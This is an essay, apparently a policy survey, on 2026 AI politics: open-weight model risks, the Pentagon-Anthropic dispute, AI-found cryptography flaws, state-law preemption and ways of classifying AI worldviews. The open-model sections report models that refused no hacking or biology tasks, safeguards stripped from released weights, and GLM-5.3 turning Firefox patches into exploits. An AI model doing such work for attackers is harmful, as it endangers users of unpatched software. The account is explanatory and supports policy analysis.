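Outside researchers can also examine an open model more closely, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that some safety research requires the weights. With the weights alone, however, researchers can test how a model behaves but cannot check what it learned from. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

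### Misuse and recall

Criminals can download the weights as well. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as AISI notes, and users can remove any safeguards it built in. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that testers gave it.

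Its successor, GLM-5.3, could help an attacker exploit the delay between a security fix and the update that delivers it. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's code before users receive them, so anyone who studies a fix can work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The victim would need to click only once. A company running a closed model might have noticed this work and closed the account.

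In October, after a wave of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but believed more people were now working to repair the internet's software.

### Single points of failure

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access creates its own dangers, because products that rely on the same few models share their flaws. They compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that worms written for it could spread widely. Restriction also draws attention away from other defences, which leaves a country badly prepared if someone leaks the weights or an enemy trains an equally capable model.

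Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same model, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds a way to make it leak patients' records. In one year out of ten, every hospital is exposed at once. If the hospitals are split evenly among five unrelated models, each with the same risk, some hospitals are exposed in 41 per cent of years, but all of them are exposed only about once in 100,000 years. The average number of hospitals exposed each year is the same, but there are nearly always unaffected hospitals that can take over urgent work.

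The example supports having several unrelated models, whether open or closed. Five competing closed models would protect the hospitals, but if every hospital downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would all be exposed to the same flaws. Attackers could also search for those flaws unobserved on their own copies. The argument is therefore stronger against licensing rules that keep competitors out than against a ban on publishing weights.

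Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that automated searches for software flaws help defenders more than attackers, so restricting these searches would backfire. The Firefox result is a partial exception, because the defenders found the flaws first but an attacker could exploit them before users received the fix. Faster updates would close that gap without any restriction on AI.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

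A developer can also publish a model but try to leave out its dangerous skills. Narayanan and Kapoor count removing such skills as a kind of restriction, since the developer makes the decision. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do.

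On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, so filtering doubled the failure rate. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, which means filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and Moonshot had trained the new model heavily to program.

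The filtering achieved Moonshot's stated aim on this test, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 per cent. But it probably did little to hinder attackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests what the filtered model can still do by having it attack simulated company networks, and compares it with Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos in two. Neither broke into the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and nobody was defending the networks. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

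### A head start measured in months

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what they measure. Raschka uses an index of general ability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. In October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the best open model on the cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3. It scored 160, while the leading closed models scored 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

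| What the estimate covers | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, American open models only (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

All these figures are rough. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have trained on.

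The most useful figure for anyone who wants to restrict access is how much warning defenders get. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, so defenders had had about two months to prepare. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December, but this gave defenders no extra time to prepare for Kimi because its weights were already public.

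With a gap this short, restrictions can delay the spread of an ability but seldom prevent it. In June, according to Martin, the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Five months later, anyone abroad could download a model that performed about as well in AISI's tests.

The delay still helps if defenders use it. If they fix half of the remaining flaws in their software every two months, a two-month head start leaves half of those flaws open to attack, while six months leaves an eighth. But six months is rarely enough to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population, so a restriction meant to stop someone from making a virus would have to last for years. That would require China's cooperation, because the best open models are Chinese.

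Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo but left Moonshot's Kimi available to criminals everywhere. Tighter chip controls might slow Chinese developers, but Constantin notes that the White House has already accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

Staged release is more promising because it gives defenders a head start without permanently excluding everyone else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners first access to GLM-5.3.

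### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that keeps its model closed can refuse even its own government. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products might endanger the systems that rely on them.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation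 Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army cannot safely depend on software that its supplier might change or withhold during a war. The government's supporters can add that voters choose who runs the armed forces but not who sits on Anthropic's board.

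Anthropic's supporters can reply that suppliers often limit how customers may use a product, and that a customer who dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. The designation goes further than buying elsewhere, because it labels the company a danger. A company also has reason to ask for more than a promise to obey the law, because many limits on surveillance date from a time when officials had to read what they collected themselves, a practical check that AI removes.

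The government's argument would also make OpenAI and Google security risks, because any company that runs a closed model can influence that model. Anthropic differs mainly in having said openly what it would object to, which is why the question of retaliation matters so much.

The Pentagon could avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers. This would give it the same independence that foreign governments want from American suppliers, with a similar drawback. The best American open model is about six months behind the frontier, and the best open model overall comes from Beijing.

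### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but needs vastly longer to recover them from the result. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the government wants everyone to adopt quickly.

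Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency reportedly wanted a small team in close contact with it to do any further work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, says the agency is pushing back on these reports. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes of the agency's efforts, "In some ways, it's like a secret regulatory regime."

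In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government about "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

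The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued that week against slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she called for careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The best evidence for this is that the two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third may do the same.

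Secrecy has worked before. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, and after talks with the NSA they kept it quiet. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. But few people worked on ciphers then, and now each new generation of models has the relevant skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI quotes, expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The companies may finish moving their own systems just in time, but many hospitals and small banks probably will not.

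The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may benefit from a flaw that others do not know about. A private request is also hard to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon's designation to court, but a judge would have nothing to review if the request to pause were informal.

Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. This makes sense as a temporary measure while people switch to the new standards. But it leaves outside cryptographers with one fewer tool for testing those standards, and according to the joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

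### How each position would decide

Few people from any camp have commented on all three cases, so the verdicts in this table are inferred from each camp's writing about control in general.

| Position | Publishing Kimi's weights | The Pentagon's designation | Pausing cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | For | Against, on principle | Against |
| Techno-optimism | For | Against, if markets decide | Against |
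| Defensive acceleration | Torn | Against | Against, but fix flaws before publishing them |
| Normal technology view | For, with caution | Against | Against |
| Pacing | Against | Against | For, under a public law |
| AI populism | Torn | Torn | Suspicious of both sides |
| Sovereignty as supremacy | Against | For | For |
| Sovereignty as independence | For | A reason to avoid American suppliers | Against |

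By his own principles, Verdon should side with Anthropic whenever the government pressures it, yet he blamed the company for its clash with the Trump administration. He may think Anthropic provoked the clash by asking for regulation. But a government that can punish an AI company for its views is the kind of authority he warns against, even when he likes the government's policies.

Andreessen's faith in markets implies that the Pentagon should buy from someone else. But his manifesto also calls for America to be militarily strong, and a techno-optimist who put military strength first could side with the Pentagon.

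Kimi K3.1 Pro is a hard case for Buterin because it passes one of his two tests but may fail the other. Its open weights spread power widely, but a model that breaks into networks for $42 may help attackers more than defenders. Cryptography would be an easier case for him. Encryption is one of the best defensive technologies, so he would want researchers to keep looking for flaws and to give users time to switch before publishing any they find.

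Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who use AI to control it as far as possible. But defenders get a head start to prepare only because the companies with the best models do not publish them. If every frontier model were open from its first day, attackers would get it as soon as defenders did. Their resilience strategy therefore benefits from some of the restriction they oppose. They do allow for "limited exceptions", and a short period of early access for defenders would be a good one.

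Amodei wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models, while his company, Anthropic, fights the same government over how it may use Claude. These positions are compatible, because the power to block a model's release does not include the right to use the model for surveillance. But officials could try to gain that right by delaying approval for a company that refused a military contract. The Pentagon dispute makes this risk look real, which is a strong reason to give blocking powers to a body independent of the armed forces.

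Populists dislike both sides in the Pentagon dispute. They believe the people should rule, which implies that an elected government should be able to overrule a rich technology company. But the people would also be the targets of mass surveillance. Populists are divided over open weights too, because publishing a model's weights weakens the big companies but leaves nobody to hold responsible. Hawley wants parents to be able to sue when a chatbot harms a child, but suing a developer in Beijing over a modified copy of its model would be close to hopeless.

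Advocates of American supremacy would back the Pentagon, although the designation damages one of the companies that give America its lead. The designation is also awkward because the NSA, which is part of the same department, relies on that company to report what its models discover.

Advocates of sovereignty see the June order on Mythos as proof that Washington can cut off foreign users at will. In December, foreign governments had to rely on American companies and agencies to tell them about weaknesses in encryption those governments use. Governments that downloaded Kimi would have to wait for Moonshot to release new versions. One alternative is to train a national model, as a public consortium in Switzerland did on public supercomputers. The consortium released the weights, data and code, but it will have to keep paying for new versions if it wants to keep up.

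## Where the positions overlap and how well the categories fit

People with different worldviews often support the same policy, and people who share a worldview can disagree about it. The table lists the usual views on speed, the state, access and work for each position, and the main disagreement among its supporters.

| Position | Speed | The state | Access to models | Work | Main split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
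| Effective accelerationism | As fast as possible | Keep out | Open | Says little | Whether machines may succeed humans |
| Techno-optimism | Fast | Small | Open | New jobs will appear | Whether the state should build things itself |
| Defensive acceleration | Defence first, superintelligence later | Liability, with a pause in reserve | Mostly open | Says little | Whether to publish models that help attackers |
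| Normal technology view | Help useful AI spread | Rules for each industry, and resilience | Open, with exceptions | People will supervise AI | How much self-improving AI would change |
| Pacing | Slow the frontier | Audits and power to block models | Restrict the most dangerous | No shared answer | Whether slowing is enough or a halt is necessary |
| AI populism | Slow down or stop | Restrain the companies | Torn | Protect jobs or share profits | Left against right on ownership and unions |
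| Sovereignty as supremacy | Faster than China | Help national companies | Allies only | Retrain workers | Whether the government should run the project |
| Sovereignty as independence | Fast enough to avoid dependence | Fund and buy local products | Open | Says little | Whether to build everything or only the essentials |

A person's view on how fast AI should develop is a poor guide to how much government involvement they want. Verdon and Aschenbrenner both want America to move fast, but Verdon wants the government to stay out of the way, while Aschenbrenner expects it to take charge.

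Open weights have wide support, but their supporters have different reasons and could end up disagreeing. Verdon sees them as protection against a powerful state, while governments that want independence see them as a way to avoid relying on a foreign supplier. If the best open models keep coming from China, a health ministry in a small country may be content, but Andreessen may not be, because he wants America to lead.

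The positions cover work less than any other issue. Populists offer the most detailed proposals for people whose main worry is losing a job, which may help explain their appeal.

### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has produced unusual alliances in AI politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund (Insurance Journal, 2025).

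Even so, some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI rules and feared for popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Ted Cruz of Texas, who sponsored the ban, agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt certain laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. She told MeriTalk that the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

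The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost. The winning side also did not reject national rules. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work together on a federal framework.

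Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for a left-leaning think tank that opposes preemption, dates the first news of the attempt to 17 November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a plan to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of 50 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against the idea, according to Justen, and this attempt also failed.

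Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order puts pressure on the states instead. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state laws in court, and threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states that had them. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

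The administration also put direct pressure on fellow Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In March the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws on AI safety and discrimination. Technology companies and investors praised the framework, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) notes that it conflicted with existing laws in both Republican and Democratic states.

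States kept pursuing AI laws despite the pressure. ABC News reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In Illinois, members of both parties voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. The threats may still have influenced what lawmakers wrote. A proposal in July singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed it.

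In August the Justice Department went to court to support a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban looks very much like the consumer protection that the White House had promised to leave alone.

### What a compromise might contain

Congress has moved from proposing only a ban on state AI laws towards combining a ban with federal rules for developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft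 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group quickly complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

The draft's focus on development makes some sense. If Colorado regulates how employers use AI to choose staff, the rule mainly affects employers in Colorado, and other states can watch what happens. But a company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for California, so a strict Californian rule on training would in practice apply to the whole country. Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen's idea of learning from state experiments therefore suits laws on use better than laws on development. The Trump administration has nevertheless attacked both kinds of law.

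In September, Senate negotiators offered more in a draft bill that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let Washington block unsafe models. Supporters of pacing want Washington to have that power, but Amodei also wants to leave states mostly free to pass stricter laws.

He is in effect asking for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can add to. This would protect people in states that would otherwise do nothing. Companies that complain of a patchwork want a ceiling, which states cannot exceed. That would spare them from following 50 different rules. If a federal law required an audit every two years, Illinois could demand one every year under a floor but not under a ceiling.

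That distinction helps explain why states can defend their own laws and still want Congress to act. Later in September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Minnesota could keep its ban on fake nudes if Congress only set minimum rules, but might lose it if Congress broadly barred states from going further. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though she thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

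### Why Bannon, Hawley, Sanders and Warren agreed

Josh Hawley, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren voted against the moratorium in July 2025, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Justen calls them a "horseshoe coalition", after the idea that the far left and far right can be closer to each other than to the centre.

Bannon saw the ban as a favour to rich technologists who were using Trump. When Trump signed the executive order, Bannon mocked its backers for "two humiliating face plants" in Congress and accused them of turning the president's supporters against him. Hawley wants parents to be able to sue over harm to their children and state legislatures to be free to act. Sanders thinks AI's owners will use it to replace workers and keep the profits. Warren has spent much of her career working to protect consumers and limit the power of large companies, and in 2019 she proposed breaking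 up Amazon, Google and Facebook.

The ban threatened something each of them wanted, so they could oppose it together without agreeing on what should replace it. Even Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican who usually opposes regulation, joined them.

A well-designed offer might therefore split them. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) reports that Republican leaders considered combining preemption with rules to protect children online in the autumn of 2025. That would have given Hawley part of what he wanted, but offered Sanders nothing on ownership and Warren nothing on monopoly. It would have met only part of Blackburn's demand, since she also wanted a national privacy law. The leaders could not make the deal work that year, but the 2026 drafts take the same approach, offering safety rules in exchange for preemption.

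Sanders might accept federal preemption of state AI laws if the federal law were strict enough. His bill to pause advanced AI would apply nationwide, so he doesn't object to national control in general. In 2025 he was defending state laws against a Congress that offered no better law to replace them.

### People who cross categories

Vitalik Buterin crosses categories on purpose. He would prefer a later AGI, which puts him close to the supporters of pacing, but he also supports open-source AI, which puts him close to Verdon. He doesn't fully agree with either camp about the role of the state, since he would start with lawsuits and keep a pause in reserve. He has said much less about jobs than about whether people will still make the important decisions. His positions fall into different categories but are consistent, because he judges each policy by whether it protects people without concentrating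 power.

Dario Amodei is harder to place. Amadori and colleagues, who divide experts by what they think AI will do, cite him under all three of their headings. They use his essay on export controls as an example of the belief that the leader in AI could gain lasting dominance. They list his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which includes catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse, beside forecasts from people who expect extinction. And they cite his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for the view that AI will do most jobs and speed up science without changing the basic structure of the economy.

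These views are compatible. Someone can see a 20 per cent chance of disaster, expect cures and growth if it is avoided, and also worry about which country develops advanced AI first. But the combination annoys people who hold only one of these views. Justen reports that many of those close to Yudkowsky consider Anthropic hypocritical for building a technology it calls dangerous, while others in AI safety think a cautious company at the frontier may help prevent a disaster.

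Elon Musk's answers are much harder to reconcile. Justen recounts that Musk helped found OpenAI to stop Demis Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and started his own AI company four months later. In 2024 he supported California's safety bill, SB-1047, and in 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Meanwhile his companies built Colossus 2, and xAI went to court to overturn Minnesota's law.

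Musk widened access to xAI's first model by publishing its weights in 2024. According to Morris, he predicts that AI and robots will make jobs and money irrelevant within about a decade. The Cosmos Institute groups him with Amodei and Sam Altman, who also expect AI to create enormous wealth and want to share it.

One consistent reading is that Musk fears AI in other people's hands, and so wants rules for everyone and a leading position for himself. The Minnesota case does not fit that reading well, because it concerns fake nude images rather than control of superintelligence. Commercial interest explains it more simply. Classifying Musk only by what he says would therefore predict his endorsements but would be a poor guide to his lawsuits.

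### What each classification sorts by

Adam Thierer, an American free-market policy analyst, divided technology debates into two sides in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. One side would let inventors go ahead until someone shows that they are causing harm, while the other, which he opposes, would make them show first that their products are safe. The split works well for a dispute over licensing, but it puts Sanders, Yudkowsky and a cautious medical regulator on the same side.

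In 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published a more detailed version, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. They advise readers to listen to people's vocabulary. Doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders also ask who profits, and they put Altman and Mark Zuckerberg among the warriors because the regulations the two executives wanted would have burdened smaller rivals.

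The essay now shows how quickly such groups change. It puts Musk among the doomsayers, a label that would now cover only half of what he does, and it has no separate category for e/acc, which was then less than a year old. Vocabulary has also become a weaker clue to which group someone belongs to, since Anthropic, the Pentagon and Senator Hawley all talk about safety or security and mean different things.

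Later classifications each use a different test.

| Classification | Sorts by | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders (2023) | Vocabulary and interests | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) | The risks people emphasise | Existential risk, accelerationist, critical |
| Justen | Shared communities and funding | AI safety, ethics and bias, e/acc, the Tech Right, the MAGA base |
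| Amadori and colleagues (2026) | Forecasts | Dominance, extinction, replacement |
| Cosmos Institute (2026) | Philosophical questions | Two sides on each of five questions |
| Morris (2026) | Whether AI is good, whether it works, how fast it is moving | Hype, doom, denial, normalcy |

Whether the normal technology view counts as a separate group depends on the test used. It is one of Morris's four main groups. Justen leaves it off his list of tribes because nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians on its behalf. Oldenburg and Papyshev have no group for it. Amadori and colleagues would presumably count it under replacement, their name for every forecast in which AI takes over tasks but does not overturn the world order.

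Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, one from each group, on four points: the future hoped for, whose interests count, what to expect of science, and how much choice people have. They found that all three present the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. This describes Andreessen's manifesto and Yudkowsky and Soares's institute well, but Oldenburg and Papyshev deliberately chose manifestos, which people write to create urgency. Technical papers or private interviews might have shown much more doubt.

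Amadori and colleagues read many more sources, but two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI and the other two for Conjecture. ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Conjecture is an AI safety company whose founders have also argued publicly against the race to build it. These affiliations may have affected how the four defined their categories. They divide people who expect superintelligence soon into two groups, by whether they think anyone can control it. They put nearly everyone else in one group, which includes both Andreessen, who expects new jobs for all, and people who fear mass unemployment. They admit that this group is the most varied.

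The paper also cites *The Compendium*, a 2024 text warning of extinction, as evidence of what experts believe. Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti helped write both. None of this makes the categories wrong, and the paper acknowledges that many experts fit more than one. But the size of each group is not a reliable measure of how much support its view has.

Justen discloses that a major funder of AI safety supports his employer. His method explains who works with whom better than the others. It would have helped someone predict the alliance against the moratorium, because it treats Trump's technology allies and populist supporters as separate tribes. A classification based on forecasts would group them together. The weakness of his method is that it leaves out ideas with no organisation behind them, however many people hold them.

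Alex Chalmers organizes the Cosmos Institute's guide by question instead of by type of person. Besides regulation and jobs, he asks whether AI can be conscious, whether greater intelligence brings better values, and whether language models can produce new explanations. The question about values helps explain why people disagree about superintelligence. Someone who thinks models absorb human values from human writing will fear it less than someone who thinks a highly intelligent mind could have any goal. Chalmers offers no data for the correlations he sees between people's answers, and he is describing people who already argue about AI.

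The eight positions leave out the people in Morris's "denial" group, who think AI is harmful and does not work well. They overlap with the campaigners on the social network Bluesky who, according to Justen, despise AI products more than people who fear extinction do. Since they do not believe frontier AI is powerful, they have no reason to want it slowed for safety's sake, but they might well vote against a data centre. The evidence of AI's abilities in 2026 makes it much harder to defend the view that AI does not work well, but it does not weaken their complaints about copyright or the treatment of workers.

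### Does the public think in bundles?

Political scientists have long doubted that most voters hold linked sets of beliefs, in which one opinion predicts the others. Philip Converse called the strength of these links "constraint". In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he found that only about 2.5 per cent of Americans clearly judged parties and candidates by abstract ideas such as liberalism. Many more judged them by what they did for particular groups, or by whether times were good. AI is a newer subject than taxes or welfare, so opinions about it are probably even less organised.

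Ordinary polls cannot show how many people hold a particular combination of views, because they usually report one question at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of people want AI to slow down and 60 per cent distrust AI companies. The share who believe both could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent, and would be 36 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated. The poll would have found a solid bloc of people with a populist view of AI only if the share were at the top of that range. The November votes on data centres have the same limitation, since each recorded opinions on a single local proposal.

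Republicans and Democrats in the United States were about equally worried about AI in 2025 but differed in how much they trusted the government to regulate it. The Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI effectively. Republicans may simply have trusted a government run by their own party, in which case their answer would reflect party loyalty rather than a worldview about AI.

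Anthropic compared its own staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026. Both groups answered in August. They largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults.

The staff see research that the public does not, which is a reason to take their forecast seriously. But they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, many stand to gain financially from it, and those who responded may be the most enthusiastic. The survey is good evidence that people can agree about the present and differ greatly about the next four years. It is much weaker evidence about values, because an adult who expects an AI to win a Nobel Prize may be delighted or appalled by the prospect.

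A better study would ask the same people all four questions and group them by their patterns of answers, without deciding the groups in advance. If each question had three possible answers, there would be 81 combinations. It would support the idea that the public holds worldviews if most people fell into eight or ten of these combinations, whereas a scatter across fifty would suggest that the worldviews are held mainly by people who write essays about AI. Repeating the study with the same people a year later would show whether their answers were stable or just guesses.

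### How American the categories are

Most of these classifications describe an American debate. Morris says so, and warns that attitudes in China and parts of the global South are quite different. Even the term "populist", as used here, reflects American conditions. Sanders and Bannon can attack AI companies as a domestic elite because most of the leading ones are American. A politician in Kenya or Peru who attacked the same companies would also be attacking a foreign power, and might sound more like an advocate of sovereignty.

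The fight over preemption also depends on American institutions, whereas the European Union's AI Act applies directly in every member country. The Act sets different requirements for different kinds of AI system, with the strictest for uses it considers high-risk. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for rules where mistakes do serious harm, but Oldenburg and Papyshev object that fixed categories may miss a system that causes unexpected problems in a use considered safe.

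The Chinese and Russian governments combine positions that Americans tend to hold separately. China's leaders want rapid adoption and open models, as many American accelerationists do, but under central planning. Russia pairs the light regulation that Andreessen favors with an effort to stop depending on Western technology. Both states also limit public criticism, so published opinion is a poor guide to what people there think.

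The questions about speed, the state, access and work apply across countries better than the eight positions do. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Brazil's strategy as treating AI as a condition for economic development, often through partnerships between government and business. A Brazilian minister could agree with Andreessen that AI should spread quickly, with Klein and Thompson that the state should help, and with European advocates of sovereignty that the industry should be local. This combination is close to ordinary development policy in Brazil, though it would seem to cross three categories in Washington.
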